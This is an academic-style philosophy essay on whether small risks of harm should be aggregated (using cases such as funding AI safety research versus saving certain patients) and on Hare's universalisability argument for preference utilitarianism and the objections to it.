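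Curran imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can spend his money on a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die, or on research into the security of artificial intelligence. A country of a hundred million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and his donation to the research would halve that risk to five in ten million. The research would save 100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50 lives in expectation, so a philanthropist who maximises expected welfare would choose it.

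### Four verdicts on one donation

Ex ante views measure claims by people's prospects. Each citizen's claim is the one-in-two-million difference that the donation makes to their own chance of survival. Ex post views measure claims by possible outcomes, so whoever would suffer in one of those outcomes has a claim, even if nobody can yet tell who that will be. Curran discounts each of these claims according to how unlikely the choice is to make the difference between harm and safety. Either approach can be combined with a non-aggregative view or with limited aggregation, which makes four views.

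On an ex ante non-aggregative view, Arthur must treat the patients, since each patient's claim is about two million times as strong as any citizen's. Limited aggregation gives the same result unless the citizens' claims are relevant. To test this, Curran asks, as Voorhoeve does, whether someone with such a claim could permissibly put it ahead of the stronger one. In one case, Harry sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility, and crossing to help carries a very small risk that a car will kill him. Most people think he must cross, so a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a near-certain one.

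The ex post verdict depends on how the deaths would occur. If each citizen faced an independent risk, as with many diseases, about 100 people would die without the research and about 50 with it. Arthur could be almost sure that the research would save more than ten people. People on both sides would then have claims to be saved from death, so limited aggregation favours the research, which would save about 50 people rather than ten. A non-aggregative view also favours the research if it lets numbers break ties.

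But an AI catastrophe would kill either everybody or nobody. The donation has a one in two million chance of saving a hundred million people, and otherwise it saves no one. Each citizen's claim against death therefore shrinks to one two-millionth of its full strength, as it did ex ante. Curran adds that Arthur could not justify his choice to the patients by pointing to other people who would have died if he had saved the patients instead, because he is nearly certain that there would be no such people. A larger initial risk would not change this, because what matters is how much the donation reduces the risk.

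| View | Separate risks | One catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, non-aggregative | Patients | Patients |
| Ex ante, limited aggregation | Patients | Patients |
| Ex post, non-aggregative | Research, if numbers break ties | Patients |
| Ex post, limited aggregation | Research | Patients |

*Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* (Moreno, 2022) isolates the difference with a smaller example. We can either reduce by one in a thousand the chance that a ship carrying 1,000 people will sink, or give 1,000 sick people a medicine that reduces each one's risk of death by the same amount. Each option saves one life in expectation. The chance of saving at least one person is 0.1 per cent for the ship and 63 per cent for the medicine.

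Intermediate cases make it hard to give this difference so much weight. Suppose Arthur's hundred million citizens live in separate communities, each with its own independent one-in-a-million risk of destruction, which the research would halve. With communities of 10,000 people, the chance that the research saves anyone is about 0.5 per cent. With communities of 100 it is 39 per cent, and with communities of ten it is 99 per cent. Each citizen's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same throughout. An ex post view that favours the research when the risks are separate, but the patients when there is a single catastrophe, has to switch somewhere in this series.

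### What each approach costs

The main objection to ex ante views is that they neglect people who are certain to die but whose identities are unknown. In an example from *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024), a lottery will pick eight hundred of eight million New Yorkers to die. We can save either those eight hundred or one Californian, Ted, who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being picked, so the usual kind of ex ante view favours saving Ted. By the same reasoning, we should save Ted's left hand rather than the lives of a trillion people whom a lottery will choose from a quintillion. This seems a decisive objection to the ex ante approach as a complete account of what to do.

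Ex ante views can also make the choice depend on how many people face a small harm. Rüger imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the others. We must choose whether he shoots at the weak box, which would kill the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones, which would disfigure the people inside. Full health is worth 10, disfigurement 9.5 and death 0. If we can see who is in the weak box, any non-aggregative view requires us to spare that person. If the boxes are opaque and each hostage is equally likely to be in the weak one, a shot at that box gives everyone an expected welfare of 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. Shots at the strong boxes give everyone about 9.52. An ex ante view now favours killing one person to spare 25 others a much smaller harm. It would not do so with only a few hostages, so its verdict depends on the number of small harms.

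Johann Frick, who developed the best-known ex ante version of contractualism, accepts that it cannot be the whole of morality. He considers a trapped miner, Jones, whose rescue would use money that could make the mine safer. If the money would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent for each of 100 future miners, Frick would rescue Jones. With 1,000 future miners, the safety work would prevent 20 deaths in expectation, and he thinks refusing to do it for Jones's sake would go too far. He therefore adds a separate reason to promote people's welfare. Francis replies that if this reason allows adding up harms without limit, enough headaches will outweigh a death. If it allows adding them up only when they are comparable, it is already a theory of limited aggregation under risk, and the ex ante part seems unnecessary.

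Ex post views have the opposite fault. In another of Frick's cases, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 and full health is worth 10, the risky vaccine gives every child an expected welfare of 9.99 instead of 8. Yet about a thousand children will die from the virus if we use it, and each of them will have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg would have. An ex post non-aggregative view therefore requires the paralysing vaccine, which violates ex ante Pareto, the principle on which Harsanyi's theorem relies. Rüger accepts the violation because he thinks we should do what we know we will later wish we had done, though in extreme cases he would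 allow some aggregation or appeal to other moral reasons.

Everyday risks also cause problems. Barbara Fried points out that hardly any conduct is certain beforehand to harm anyone, since even a gun aimed at someone's head may misfire. A theory of what we owe to each other is therefore largely a theory of risk. Francis reports roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car journeys in the United States. Across a billion journeys, deaths are practically certain, and an ex post view that compares one of those deaths with each traveller's convenience would rule out much ordinary driving.

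The discount for improbability is supposed to prevent such results, but its effect depends on when we apply it. Kacper Kowalczyk suggested to Curran that we could first ask whether a harm is serious enough to be relevant and only then discount it. Deaths from an AI catastrophe would then be relevant to the patients' deaths, and the hundred million discounted claims would add up to 50. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path that would save many passengers time but expose the only inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk of being killed by falling aircraft. If we judge relevance before discounting, the passengers' convenience is irrelevant to a death, so we could not allow the flights, however small the risk.

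### Whether small chances of saving lives add up

Francis thinks limited aggregation can permit the flights and still favour the research. His central case resembles Arthur's. A hundred Texans face certain death, and there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die together. We can save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers. Francis argues that we should remove the risk, which prevents 800 deaths in expectation.

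His argument relies on a principle he takes from the separateness of persons: how strong or relevant my claim is cannot depend on how many other people have claims like mine. Suppose 99 million people must each take one ticket in a lottery with a hundred million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket dies. We can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger. Somebody will almost certainly die in the lottery, so ex post views forbid us to prevent the broken fingers. But if Bill were the only entrant, we could clearly prevent the broken fingers, just as we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital despite the tiny risk to pedestrians. Bill's own risk is the same in both cases. An ex post view has to treat the fingers as irrelevant in one case and relevant in the other only because of what might happen to other people.

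The same principle counts against treating separate risks differently from a single catastrophe. If we ought to save the eight hundred New Yorkers rather than Ted, a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death must be relevant to a certain death. That risk should remain relevant even if the New Yorkers would all die together. If the much smaller risks in Arthur's case are relevant too, he should fund the research. Francis can still allow the flights, because convenience can be relevant to a tiny risk of death without being relevant to a certain death. This holds even if the tiny risk is itself relevant to a certain death.

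This is the most plausible of the positions so far, but it has drawbacks. Harry's duty to cross the road suggests that tiny risks are not relevant to near-certain death, so Francis needs a different test of relevance from Voorhoeve's. His view also protects much less against large numbers. It prevents headaches from outweighing a death, but it can let a remote chance of saving an enormous population outweigh a certain rescue. If there is no lower limit on the relevant probabilities, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁵ people counts as 1,000 lives and outweighs the certain rescue of 999.

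Curran's alternative is hard to accept for the opposite reason. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she considers a volcano with a 0.05 per cent chance of killing all ten million inhabitants of a city. An engineering project would remove the danger and save 5,000 lives in expectation, but the same money could save Donald, who is dying of an illness elsewhere. Her argument about Arthur seems to imply that we should treat Donald, which she admits would be hard to accept. She replies that we can justify a programme of disaster prevention even if we cannot justify each project in it, because a programme can be expected to save somebody eventually.

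The reply works only if the programme is large enough. A thousand projects like the one at the volcano have a 39 per cent chance of saving anyone, and about 10,000 are needed for a 99 per cent chance. It is also unclear why a government's duty to Donald should depend on how many other volcanoes it plans to make safe. And if we may group projects together, someone could try to group research on AI, pandemics and asteroids. Curran can answer that even this larger programme is unlikely to save anybody, but that is an empirical claim about the size of the risks and how far we can reduce them. She would have to give up her conclusion if there were evidence that catastrophes are likely and preventable.

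Moreno reaches a similar conclusion from a stricter view, based on Taurek's, on which numbers never matter in themselves. She tentatively favours focusing on the near to medium term, when there will be more people than today and we still have a reasonable chance of helping them. She notes that the view can seem to favour the distant future, because if most people have yet to be born, the worst-off person who will ever live is probably among them, and so is the person with the most to gain from our help. But we have little chance of reaching that person, and measures against extinction would affect all future people together. She would support work on extinction risks if it were likely enough to succeed.

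Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that in many decisions we ought to choose one of the options with the best effects on the very long-run future. They argue that moral constraints give way when enough is at stake. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, questions this because the examples that make it attractive, such as lying to save ten lives, involve claims at least as strong as the one the constraint protects. Preventing every broken nail in the history of the universe might also involve enormous stakes, but no individual would lose much if we saved a dying person instead. A duty can have exceptions for strong claims but not for weak ones, which helps with the worry that a large enough audience would justify leaving Jones in the transmitter room.

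Heikkinen nevertheless advises longtermists to argue against these views rather than accommodate them. Most longtermist projects offer either small benefits to a great many people or a tiny chance of a large benefit. A foundation that reliably treats minor ailments for centuries is an example of the first, and AI safety research is an example of the second.

### Whether someone never created has a claim

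Curran assumes that future people have the same claims as people alive now, so her argument does not depend on who will exist. Heikkinen points out that preventing extinction mainly benefits people by bringing them into existence. He suggests that this is a smaller benefit than escaping extreme poverty, so it would give them a weaker claim. Many philosophers doubt that being brought into existence is a benefit at all.

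John Broome gives an argument for this doubt. If it were better for Ann to exist than never to exist, it would have been worse for her never to exist. But if she had never existed, there would have been no Ann for it to be worse for. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz reply that existence can be better for Ann if she exists, even though non-existence would not have been worse for her. Rüger objects that if we rank outcomes only by what is better for people, this reply makes the ranking depend on what we do. Creating Ann would be better only if we did create her, so we couldn't use the ranking to decide whether to create her.

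If people who never exist have no claims, we have no claim-based reason to create happy minds, however many there could be. A view based only on claims therefore does not require anyone to sacrifice ten billion humans to make room for 10¹⁵ new minds with slightly good lives. This rules out a duty to make such sacrifices for new populations more completely than a limit on adding claims together does, because the new minds have no claims to add.

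The problem arises when we can choose who will exist. Suppose Jane will have a welfare of 5 whatever we do, and we can also create either Ian, with a welfare of 10, or Kim, with a welfare of 1. It seems clear we should create Ian. But nobody can complain if we create Kim, because Jane is no worse off, Kim has a life worth living and would not otherwise have existed, and Ian does not exist. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It affects most large decisions about the future, because they change who meets whom and when children are conceived, and so who is born. A policy may therefore wrong none of the people alive a few centuries from now, even if they are much worse off than the people who would have lived under a different policy.

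Ralf Bader tries to solve the problem without an impersonal total by letting one person take another's place in the comparison. On his view, creating Ian at welfare level 10 is better than creating Kim at level 1, because Ian takes Kim's place at a higher level. The method works only for populations of equal size, so it cannot rank a world with Ian at 1 against a world with Ian and Jane both at 10, although Ian is much better off in the second world and Jane has an excellent life. A single extra birth among billions of people would make two futures incomparable.

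Jeff McMahan suggests that causing someone to have a good life may be good for them without being better for them than never existing, and that such a benefit may count for less than an equal benefit to someone who exists anyway. This gives us a reason to create Ian instead of Kim. But if we add these benefits up and each counts for a tenth as much, ten times as many happy minds will carry the same total weight as before.

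A child whose life contains only suffering should have a complaint against whoever chose to create them, even though we cannot say that non-existence would have been better for the child. Rüger therefore allows complaints from anyone who has negative welfare and could have been spared it. On this view, we have two kinds of reason not to create miserable people (their complaints and the badness of the outcome) but only one kind of reason to create happy people (the value of the outcome).

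### Adding impersonal value to personal claims

Rüger's own solution is a hybrid that counts both the overall value of an outcome, again measured by total welfare, and the complaints of people who could have been better off. The total explains why we should create Ian instead of Kim. Complaints explain what we should do when the totals are equal, as when we can create either Ian at 10 and Jane at 5, or Jane at 10 and Kim at 5. We should create Jane and Kim, because otherwise Jane could object that we could easily have doubled her welfare.

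Michael Otsuka defends a similar hybrid but gives much less weight to complaints from people whose existence depends on our choice. If we could also create nobody, Jane's existence would depend on our choice, and a slightly higher total could then justify leaving her at 5. Otsuka includes the option of creating nobody because he thinks we have no duty to create happy people. Rüger argues that denying this duty is hard to combine with a reason to promote impersonal value, because if a good life makes the outcome better and nobody has any reason to object to it, we ought to create it. Rüger accepts that we can have such a duty.

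Hybrids also produce odd incentives. Suppose we can create Ian with welfare 10 and Jane with 5, create both of them at 9, or create two other people at just under 9. If we create Ian and Jane at 9, Ian can complain that he might have had 10. Creating the other two would avoid any complaint, because their lives could not have gone better. Rüger suggests either accepting this result or replying to Ian that the only way to give him more would have left Jane with a much stronger complaint. The reply seems better, since it is hard to believe that we should create people with worse lives just so that nobody can complain.

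More seriously, the impersonal part of a hybrid view can bring back the conclusion that claims were meant to block. Suppose we can replace ten billion existing humans, who would each lose 50 units of welfare, with new minds that would each have 0.01 units. The total view requires the replacement once there are more than 5 × 10¹³ new minds. If the hybrid weights each human's complaint at 1,000 times the welfare lost and adds the complaints together, the threshold rises to about 5 × 10¹⁶. If it counts only the strongest complaint, as a non-aggregative view would, that complaint counts for 50,000 units and raises the threshold by a negligible five million minds. Rüger's worry about choices that affect the distant future therefore applies to his own hybrid.

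We could avoid this by letting impersonal value decide only when nobody has a complaint. The humans would then be safe, and we would still create Ian instead of Kim. But suppose that creating Ian also reduces Jane's welfare from 5 to 4.99. Her tiny complaint would now require us to create Kim. Nearly every policy that affects future generations makes somebody worse off, so impersonal value would hardly ever make a difference. A compromise would let it override small complaints but never large ones. This would still protect the humans, but enough slightly good lives could outweigh a complaint just below the cut-off.

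## Universalisability, Hare's argument from it, and its rejection

Views based on claims, and hybrids that add impersonal value to them, differ from utilitarianism over how to combine people's interests. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the British philosopher R. M. Hare argued that the meaning of "ought", together with the facts about what people want, commits anyone who makes moral judgements to preference utilitarianism. On this view, we ought to add up people's preferences, counting each in proportion to its strength, and satisfy them as far as possible. Hare did not believe in moral facts, so if his argument works, denying moral facts does not let us avoid the duty to maximise total welfare.

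### Mackie's three stages

Hare's argument begins from universalisability. J. L. Mackie, who also denied that there are moral facts, thought that philosophers used this word for several different requirements. In *Ethics* (1977), he separated three stages, each more demanding than the one before:

1. Ignoring who is involved: a moral judgement can't depend on the identity of particular people, only on general features that anyone could have.
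2. Changing places: I must be able to accept the judgement when I imagine myself in the other person's position, but with my own tastes and ideals.
3. Taking on other people's tastes and ideals: I must also give weight to what other people want and value, even if I don't share it.

Suppose a driver wants to move a stranger's bicycle to make room for his car, and the cyclist dislikes other people touching it. The principle that drivers may move bicycles that are in their way refers to no particular person, so the driver can apply it to everyone. If he imagines changing places with the cyclist, so that the bicycle is his, but he is easy-going about his possessions, he still sees nothing wrong with moving it. He has to take the cyclist's dislike seriously only when he imagines sharing it.

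Universalisability here means ignoring who is involved. According to the blog Atheist Ethicist (2016), Mackie kept universality after dropping the idea that moral claims have an authority of their own, much as scientists kept the word "atom" after dropping the idea that atoms are indivisible. But he did not think the meaning of moral words goes so far as to require us to adopt other people's tastes and ideals, which is the stage that leads towards utilitarianism.

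### From "ought" to a sum of preferences

Hare had used a simpler argument in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). Suppose A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to have their debtors imprisoned. If B judges that he ought to have A imprisoned, he has to accept that C ought to have him imprisoned too. On Hare's account, sincerely accepting this means wanting it to happen, and B almost certainly doesn't want it. He therefore can't sincerely make the original judgement. The argument still applies if B has no debts, because he has to say what should happen in an imaginary case in which he is the debtor. Lemasters explains in *Hare on Universalizability* that the argument only forces B to give up a judgement. B can escape the argument by saying that it doesn't matter morally whether he has A imprisoned.

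The argument in *Moral Thinking* has a positive conclusion. It has four steps:

1. To judge sincerely that I ought to do something is to prescribe it, and so to want it done.
2. If I prescribe something morally, I prescribe it for every case with the same general features, including imaginary cases in which I have another person's position, character and preferences.
3. If I fully know what another person prefers, I acquire an equally strong preference about what should happen to me if I were in their place.
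4. Everyone's preferences are now mine, so I weigh them as I would weigh my own conflicting desires, and I prescribe whatever satisfies them best overall.

The third step was new. Coetzee (1992) points out in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism* that Hare had previously claimed to need only the logic of moral words.

Hare's own example was a driver who wants to move a cyclist's bicycle so that he can park. Suppose his preference for moving it has a strength of 5, and her preference that he leave it alone has a strength of 2. Once he fully understands her preference, he also has a preference of strength 2 that the bicycle not be moved if he were in her position. Hare compares him to a driver who owns both the car and the bicycle, and who would move the bicycle because he cares more about parking. Since 5 − 2 = 3, the driver ought to move the bicycle. If three bicycles are in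 the way and each owner has a preference of 2 against his moving theirs, the total is 5 − 6 = −1, and he ought to park elsewhere.

Hare's argument avoids the gap that Harsanyi's theorem leaves between ranking one option higher and being obliged to choose it, because "ought" is already in Hare's premises. His argument also applies very widely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* entry, Hare did not think that "I" implies being human, so I have to consider being anything my action might affect. He thought I could even imagine being a stove or a mountain, but that there would be no point, since I couldn't then care what happened to me.

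Hare's argument doesn't depend on moral facts. He was an expressivist who held that moral judgements express prescriptions instead of describing how things are, and that no set of facts implies an "ought". His argument binds only people who choose to make moral judgements. He tried to persuade everyone else by appealing to their own interests, but Lebon, in *Hare and Moral Thinking*, objects that an egoist does best if everybody else is moral and he isn't. One person's failure to pay tax in full doesn't affect whether fifty million others pay. Laws and public disapproval give an egoist some reason to behave well, but much selfish behaviour is neither illegal nor frowned upon.

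Hare thought we would usually do more good by following simple principles, such as not lying, than by going through this reasoning every day, because most of us have little time and are good at deceiving ourselves. The full argument belongs to what he called critical thinking, which we need for choosing those principles and settling conflicts between them. A sheriff who could prevent a lynching by executing one suspect should therefore be so averse to judicial murder that he refuses. Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, thought this a good answer to many far-fetched counterexamples, because moral habits have to suit the world as it is. But it does not remove the duty to maximise. If we really did have to choose between ten billion humans and enough small minds with preferences of their own, critical thinking would lead us to favour the small minds.

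### Whether knowing a preference means sharing it

Hare's third step is more convincing for pain than for some other preferences. If I vividly imagine being trapped in a burning house, I want someone to rescue me if that ever happens. But Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, observes that although he would want to hurt people if he were a sadist, knowing this does not make him now want to hurt people if he becomes one.

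Hare could restrict the step to preferences that we don't consider corrupt or irrational, but people disagree about which preferences those are. A puritan who thinks the desire for idle pleasure is corrupt would leave it out, while a hedonist would include it. The argument would then no longer lead everybody to the same sum, so people could reach different conclusions from the same facts.

Hare defended his argument by claiming that "I" is partly prescriptive. On his view, thinking of somebody as me, even in an imaginary case, already involves caring about satisfying that person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry tests this claim with the example of Napoleon, who badly wanted to win at Waterloo. If I imagine being Napoleon, perhaps I have to give his wish some weight. But Hare's argument requires me to give it exactly as much weight as an equally strong wish of anybody else at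 the battle, and it is hard to see how the meanings of "ought" and "I" could establish that.

We may not even be able to say how strong a preference is. Suppose I feel a strong urge to do something but don't do it, while you do it without noticing any urge. The entry suggests there may be no answer to which of us wanted it more. Every utilitarian who counts preferences has this problem, but it is particularly awkward for Hare, who claims I cannot know your preference without acquiring one of exactly the same strength.

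Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, defends a more restricted argument of the same kind. This argument puts important constraints on the moral judgements people can make, but it does not establish utilitarianism by itself.

### Several people treated as one

Even if the driver acquires everyone's preferences, those preferences may not conflict. A driver who owns both the car and the bicycle has two desires about the same situation and can satisfy only one. If someone else owns the bicycle, the driver's original preference is about the actual situation, and his new one is about an imaginary situation in which he is the cyclist. He can therefore move the bicycle without frustrating any preference about the imaginary situation. Rabinowicz calls this the No-Conflict Problem.

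Hare seems to solve it with universalisability, since a moral judgement has to cover both the driver's actual situation and the one in which he is the cyclist. The driver tries to extend his preference for moving the bicycle to the second situation. His preference of 5 outweighs the opposing preference of 2, so he can prescribe moving the bicycle in both. With three cyclists, however, he has three imaginary situations to consider, and in each his preference of 5 again outweighs a single opposing preference of 2. He therefore moves all the bicycles, although the owners' preferences add up to 6. On this reading, Hare's method gives the same result as Scanlon's pairwise comparison and conflicts with utilitarianism.

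Ingmar Persson proposed a device much like Harsanyi's impartial observer, in which the driver pretends that he is equally likely to be any of the four people. The expected value of moving the bicycles is then (5 − 2 − 2 − 2)/4 = −0.25, so he ought to leave them. Hare did not want his argument to depend on pretence, and Rabinowicz agrees that if we only pretend to accept a premise, we have no reason to actually accept the conclusion.

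Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg tried a different repair. The driver begins with preferences of 5, −2, −2 and −2 about the four situations. To make a moral judgement, he needs the same preference x about all of them, and Rabinowicz and Strömberg suggest he should reach it by changing his original preferences as little as possible. The right value of x depends on how we measure the size of a change. The table shows the results for this driver, and for a second driver with a preference of 7, under three measures that Rabinowicz discusses. A negative number means the driver ought to leave the bicycles alone.

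| What the driver minimises | x for a driver at 5 | x for a driver at 7 | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the squared changes | −0.25 | 0.25 | Take the average |
| Sum of the changes | −2 | −2 | Take the middle value |
| Largest single change | 1.5 | 2.5 | Take the midpoint of the two extremes |

Only the squared measure agrees with utilitarianism in both cases. If the driver minimises the sum of the changes, three cyclists who barely mind will outweigh him even if he urgently needs to park. If he minimises the largest change, he may move any number of bicycles as long as no owner's preference is as strong as his, which is pairwise comparison again. So whether preferences add up depends on the choice of measure, and we can't work out which measure to use from the meaning of "ought". Rabinowicz also admits to being puzzled that the squared measure leads to utilitarianism. The measure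 gives extra weight to large changes, which looks like a concern for fairness, and utilitarianism has no such concern.

Daniel Elstein suggested to Rabinowicz that the driver could universalise each preference before weighing them. There would then be one moral consideration of strength 5 in favour of moving the bicycles and three of strength 2 against it. All four would apply in every situation, so they would conflict, and the total would be −1, against moving them. Rabinowicz thinks this is closer to what Hare had in mind, but he doesn't know what justifies universalising the preferences separately. Universalisability applies to the driver's final judgement, which the driver has not yet made at this stage.

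Zeno Vendler denied that there was a problem. He argued that when I imagine being the cyclist, I am still thinking of the actual situation, but from her point of view. All the preferences are then about the same event, and they conflict in the ordinary way. Rabinowicz replies that this removes my reason for acquiring the cyclist's preferences. I care about what happens to me in imaginary cases because the person in them is me. If I am only seeing the cyclist's situation through her eyes, the person in it is still the cyclist, and concern for myself doesn't give me her preferences. Hare therefore has to explain either why preferences about separate imaginary situations conflict or, if the situations aren't separate, why I would share those preferences at all.

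### Fanatics and equal weight

In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare conceded that a fanatic could resist his argument. A creditor might be so convinced that debtors deserve prison that he would prescribe it even for himself. Hare later tried to answer the fanatic by treating ideals as preferences. Suppose the creditor's preference for imprisoning debtors has a strength of 10, and a debtor's preference for staying free has a strength of 50. If the creditor fully understands the debtor's preference, he acquires an equally strong preference not to be imprisoned if he were the debtor, and this outweighs his ideal. He can go on prescribing prison only if he cares about his ideal more than the debtor cares about freedom. Hare thought such people were possible but very unlikely.

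This reply protects the debtor from one fanatic but not from six, whose preferences add up to 60. Hare could reduce the problem by counting only people's preferences about their own experiences. He was inclined to count the others too, and wrote that "a full account of the matter would assign weight to all preferences". That would include preferences about the neighbours' sex lives, and perhaps preferences held by people who are now dead. About a hundred billion human beings have lived and died. If each had a preference of strength 0.1 that their descendants keep some religious practice, their preferences would outweigh those of eight billion living people who each had a preference of strength 1 for giving it up.

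Nagel and Gale raise a more basic objection, about equal weight. Nagel imagines a libertarian who thinks it wrong to tax him to support poor single mothers, and a socialist who thinks the rich ought to pay. The libertarian would say the same if he were one of the mothers, and the socialist would say the same whoever the rich were. Both make universal judgements, but they disagree about how much liberty and equality matter. Hare has to say that at least one of them has made a factual or logical mistake. Nagel thinks Hare has smuggled a moral intuition into his account of moral language, namely that I ought not to prefer my own lesser good to the greater good of someone else.

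In *Hare's Error*, Gale grants Hare's account of what moral words mean. Universalisability requires us to treat like cases alike, but it doesn't determine how much weight to give each person within a case. We could, for instance, give owners' preferences three times the weight of the preferences of people who want to move their property. A single cyclist would then outweigh the driver by 6 to 5. This rule applies to everyone who owns anything, so it is as universal as Hare's. Gale concludes that Hare's premises are compatible with many theories besides utilitarianism. This seems right, and it means Hare's argument fails even if we accept everything he says about "ought".

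In *Rights, utility, and universalization*, Mackie (1984) preferred a theory that starts from basic rights to life, health, liberty and the pursuit of happiness, because he thought that adding up preferences neglects the separateness of persons. Hare (1984) replied that he found it "rather mysterious" that people who believe in a right to equal concern should object when utilitarians give equal weight to everyone's equal interests. But giving everyone the same rights also shows equal concern, as does comparing their claims one by one, so Hare would need to show that adding up people's interests is the only way to show it.

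Singer (1990), in *Reasoning towards utilitarianism*, agrees with Mackie that analysing the meanings of words cannot compel anyone to become a utilitarian. But he argues that Hare can still reach his conclusion by borrowing some of Mackie's arguments. Mackie's denial of objective values could help. The creditor may think that his ideal deserves special treatment because it is true, whereas the debtor merely wants to stay out of prison. If no ideals are true, the creditor can't draw this distinction, and his ideal seems to count only as something he happens to want.

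Anti-realism would then lead towards utilitarianism. But if no ideals are true, neither is the ideal of giving everyone's preferences equal weight, and someone who doesn't share it has made no mistake. So denying moral facts may weaken the fanatic's objection to utilitarianism, but it doesn't give him a reason to become a utilitarian.

### People who might exist

Hare extended his argument to people we could create. If I am glad that I exist, he reasoned, then I prescribe that my parents bring me into existence, other things being equal. When I universalise this, I have to prescribe that other parents bring people relevantly like me into existence. He concluded that we ought to create new people if doing so increases the total satisfaction of preferences. Hare thought this had consequences for population policy, abortion and fertility treatment, though not very radical ones.

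The Stanford Encyclopedia entry questions what I am glad about. If I am glad that the world contains a life as good as mine, I may want it to contain more of them. But Hare also supposed that a woman might be glad that she exists instead of someone else who would have been equally fortunate. It is less clear that this attitude has any implications for creating other people.

Changing places also raises a difficulty when the choice is whether to create someone. In the debtor's case, I imagine being someone who suffers if I choose wrongly. If I decide not to create a person, nobody is in that position, just as there was nobody to have a claim. Hare thought it pointless to imagine being a stove because I couldn't then care what happened to me, and the same is surely true of never existing. His argument seems to rely only on the preferences of people who do exist.

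Even if we accept the extension, it covers fewer creatures than the total view does. An oyster may feel mild pleasure, but it is unlikely to be glad that it exists, so the argument gives us no reason to create oysters. It still applies to any creature that can be even slightly glad that it exists, and enough such creatures could outweigh the preferences of everyone alive.

### Judgements about oneself alone

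Some philosophers reject universalisability. In Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*, a naval officer falsely accuses Billy, a young sailor. Billy's stammer stops him from answering, so he lashes out and accidentally kills the officer. The penalty is death, and Captain Vere condemns Billy despite considering him morally innocent. In 1965 Peter Winch wrote that he himself could not have condemned Billy. Thomas (1997) reports in *Values Reasons and Perspectives* that Winch nevertheless thought there was a sense in which Vere had acted rightly, given how the situation looked to someone involved in it.

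Winch was criticising Sidgwick, who held that if an act is right for me, it is right for anyone whose nature and circumstances are similar in the important respects. Winch thought that an agent who faces a dilemma like Vere's learns something about himself, not about what anyone in his position ought to do. *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* defends this view against moral realists who would insist that either Vere or Winch had misperceived the situation.

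Sidgwick's principle mentions the agent's nature, so a follower of Sidgwick could reply that Vere and Winch had different natures. Perhaps anyone with Vere's sense of duty ought to condemn Billy, and anyone who would find condemning him morally impossible ought to refuse. Winch could answer that a person often discovers which kind of agent he is only by deciding, so the principle can't help him decide. This is a fair point about deliberation, but it doesn't show that the principle is false.

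Others deny that Winch's examples support his view. Alweiss (2003), in *On Moral Dilemmas*, argues that we face moral dilemmas only when moral theory fails to give an answer, so such cases do not show that moral problems have a force independent of theory. Bessemans (2012), in *Universalizability in Moral Judgments*, agrees with Winch that moral judgements should take account of who the agent is, but argues that Winch's judgement is inconsistent.

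Alasdair MacIntyre had made a broader case against universalisability in *What Morality Is Not* (1957), arguing that only some moral judgements are universalisable. He considered a pacifist who says that he ought not to fight but cannot condemn responsible people who do. He also discussed Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime France who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, and who might choose without thinking that others should do the same. Captain Oates, who walked out into the Antarctic snow to give his companions a better chance of survival, did more than duty could require of everyone. MacIntyre thought that the demand to judge everybody by the same standard was a liberal political value, which philosophers such as Hare had mistaken for a rule of logic. We may blame someone who violates this demand for being inconsistent, but we don't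 find what he says meaningless.

Don Locke answered that declining to blame someone is different from thinking they acted rightly. The student can believe it would be wrong for anyone in his position to stay at home, and still regard those who stay as within their rights. He could even hold that each person ought to do what they sincerely believe is right, which is a universal principle even though people with different beliefs would have to act differently to follow it. Similarly, if I ought to see *Hamlet* because I would enjoy it, then so should anyone else who would enjoy it, but the same reason doesn't apply to people who would be bored.

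This deals with the pacifist and the student, but Locke thought it also made universalisability trivial, because it now amounts to the claim that cases are alike unless they are different. If he is right, there is little to gain by rejecting universalisability, because such a weak requirement can't force anybody to become a utilitarian.

### Universal principles that favour oneself

Someone who wants to avoid Hare's conclusion can therefore keep universalisability and adopt an agent-relative principle. Suppose everyone ought to give their own preferences three times the weight of other people's. With three cyclists, the driver counts 3 × 5 = 15 for moving the bicycles and 6 for leaving them, so he ought to move them. Each cyclist counts 3 × 2 + 2 + 2 = 10 for leaving them and 5 for moving them, so she ought to stop him. The principle gives the driver and the cyclists conflicting aims, but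 it treats them alike, since each would have the other's aim if they swapped places.

Like the unequal weights that Harsanyi's theorem allows, this kind of partiality only raises the number of people needed to outweigh someone. Eight cyclists have a total preference of 16, which is more than the driver's 15. To avoid the duty completely, a person has to give their own concerns priority whatever the numbers, or limit how much others can demand.

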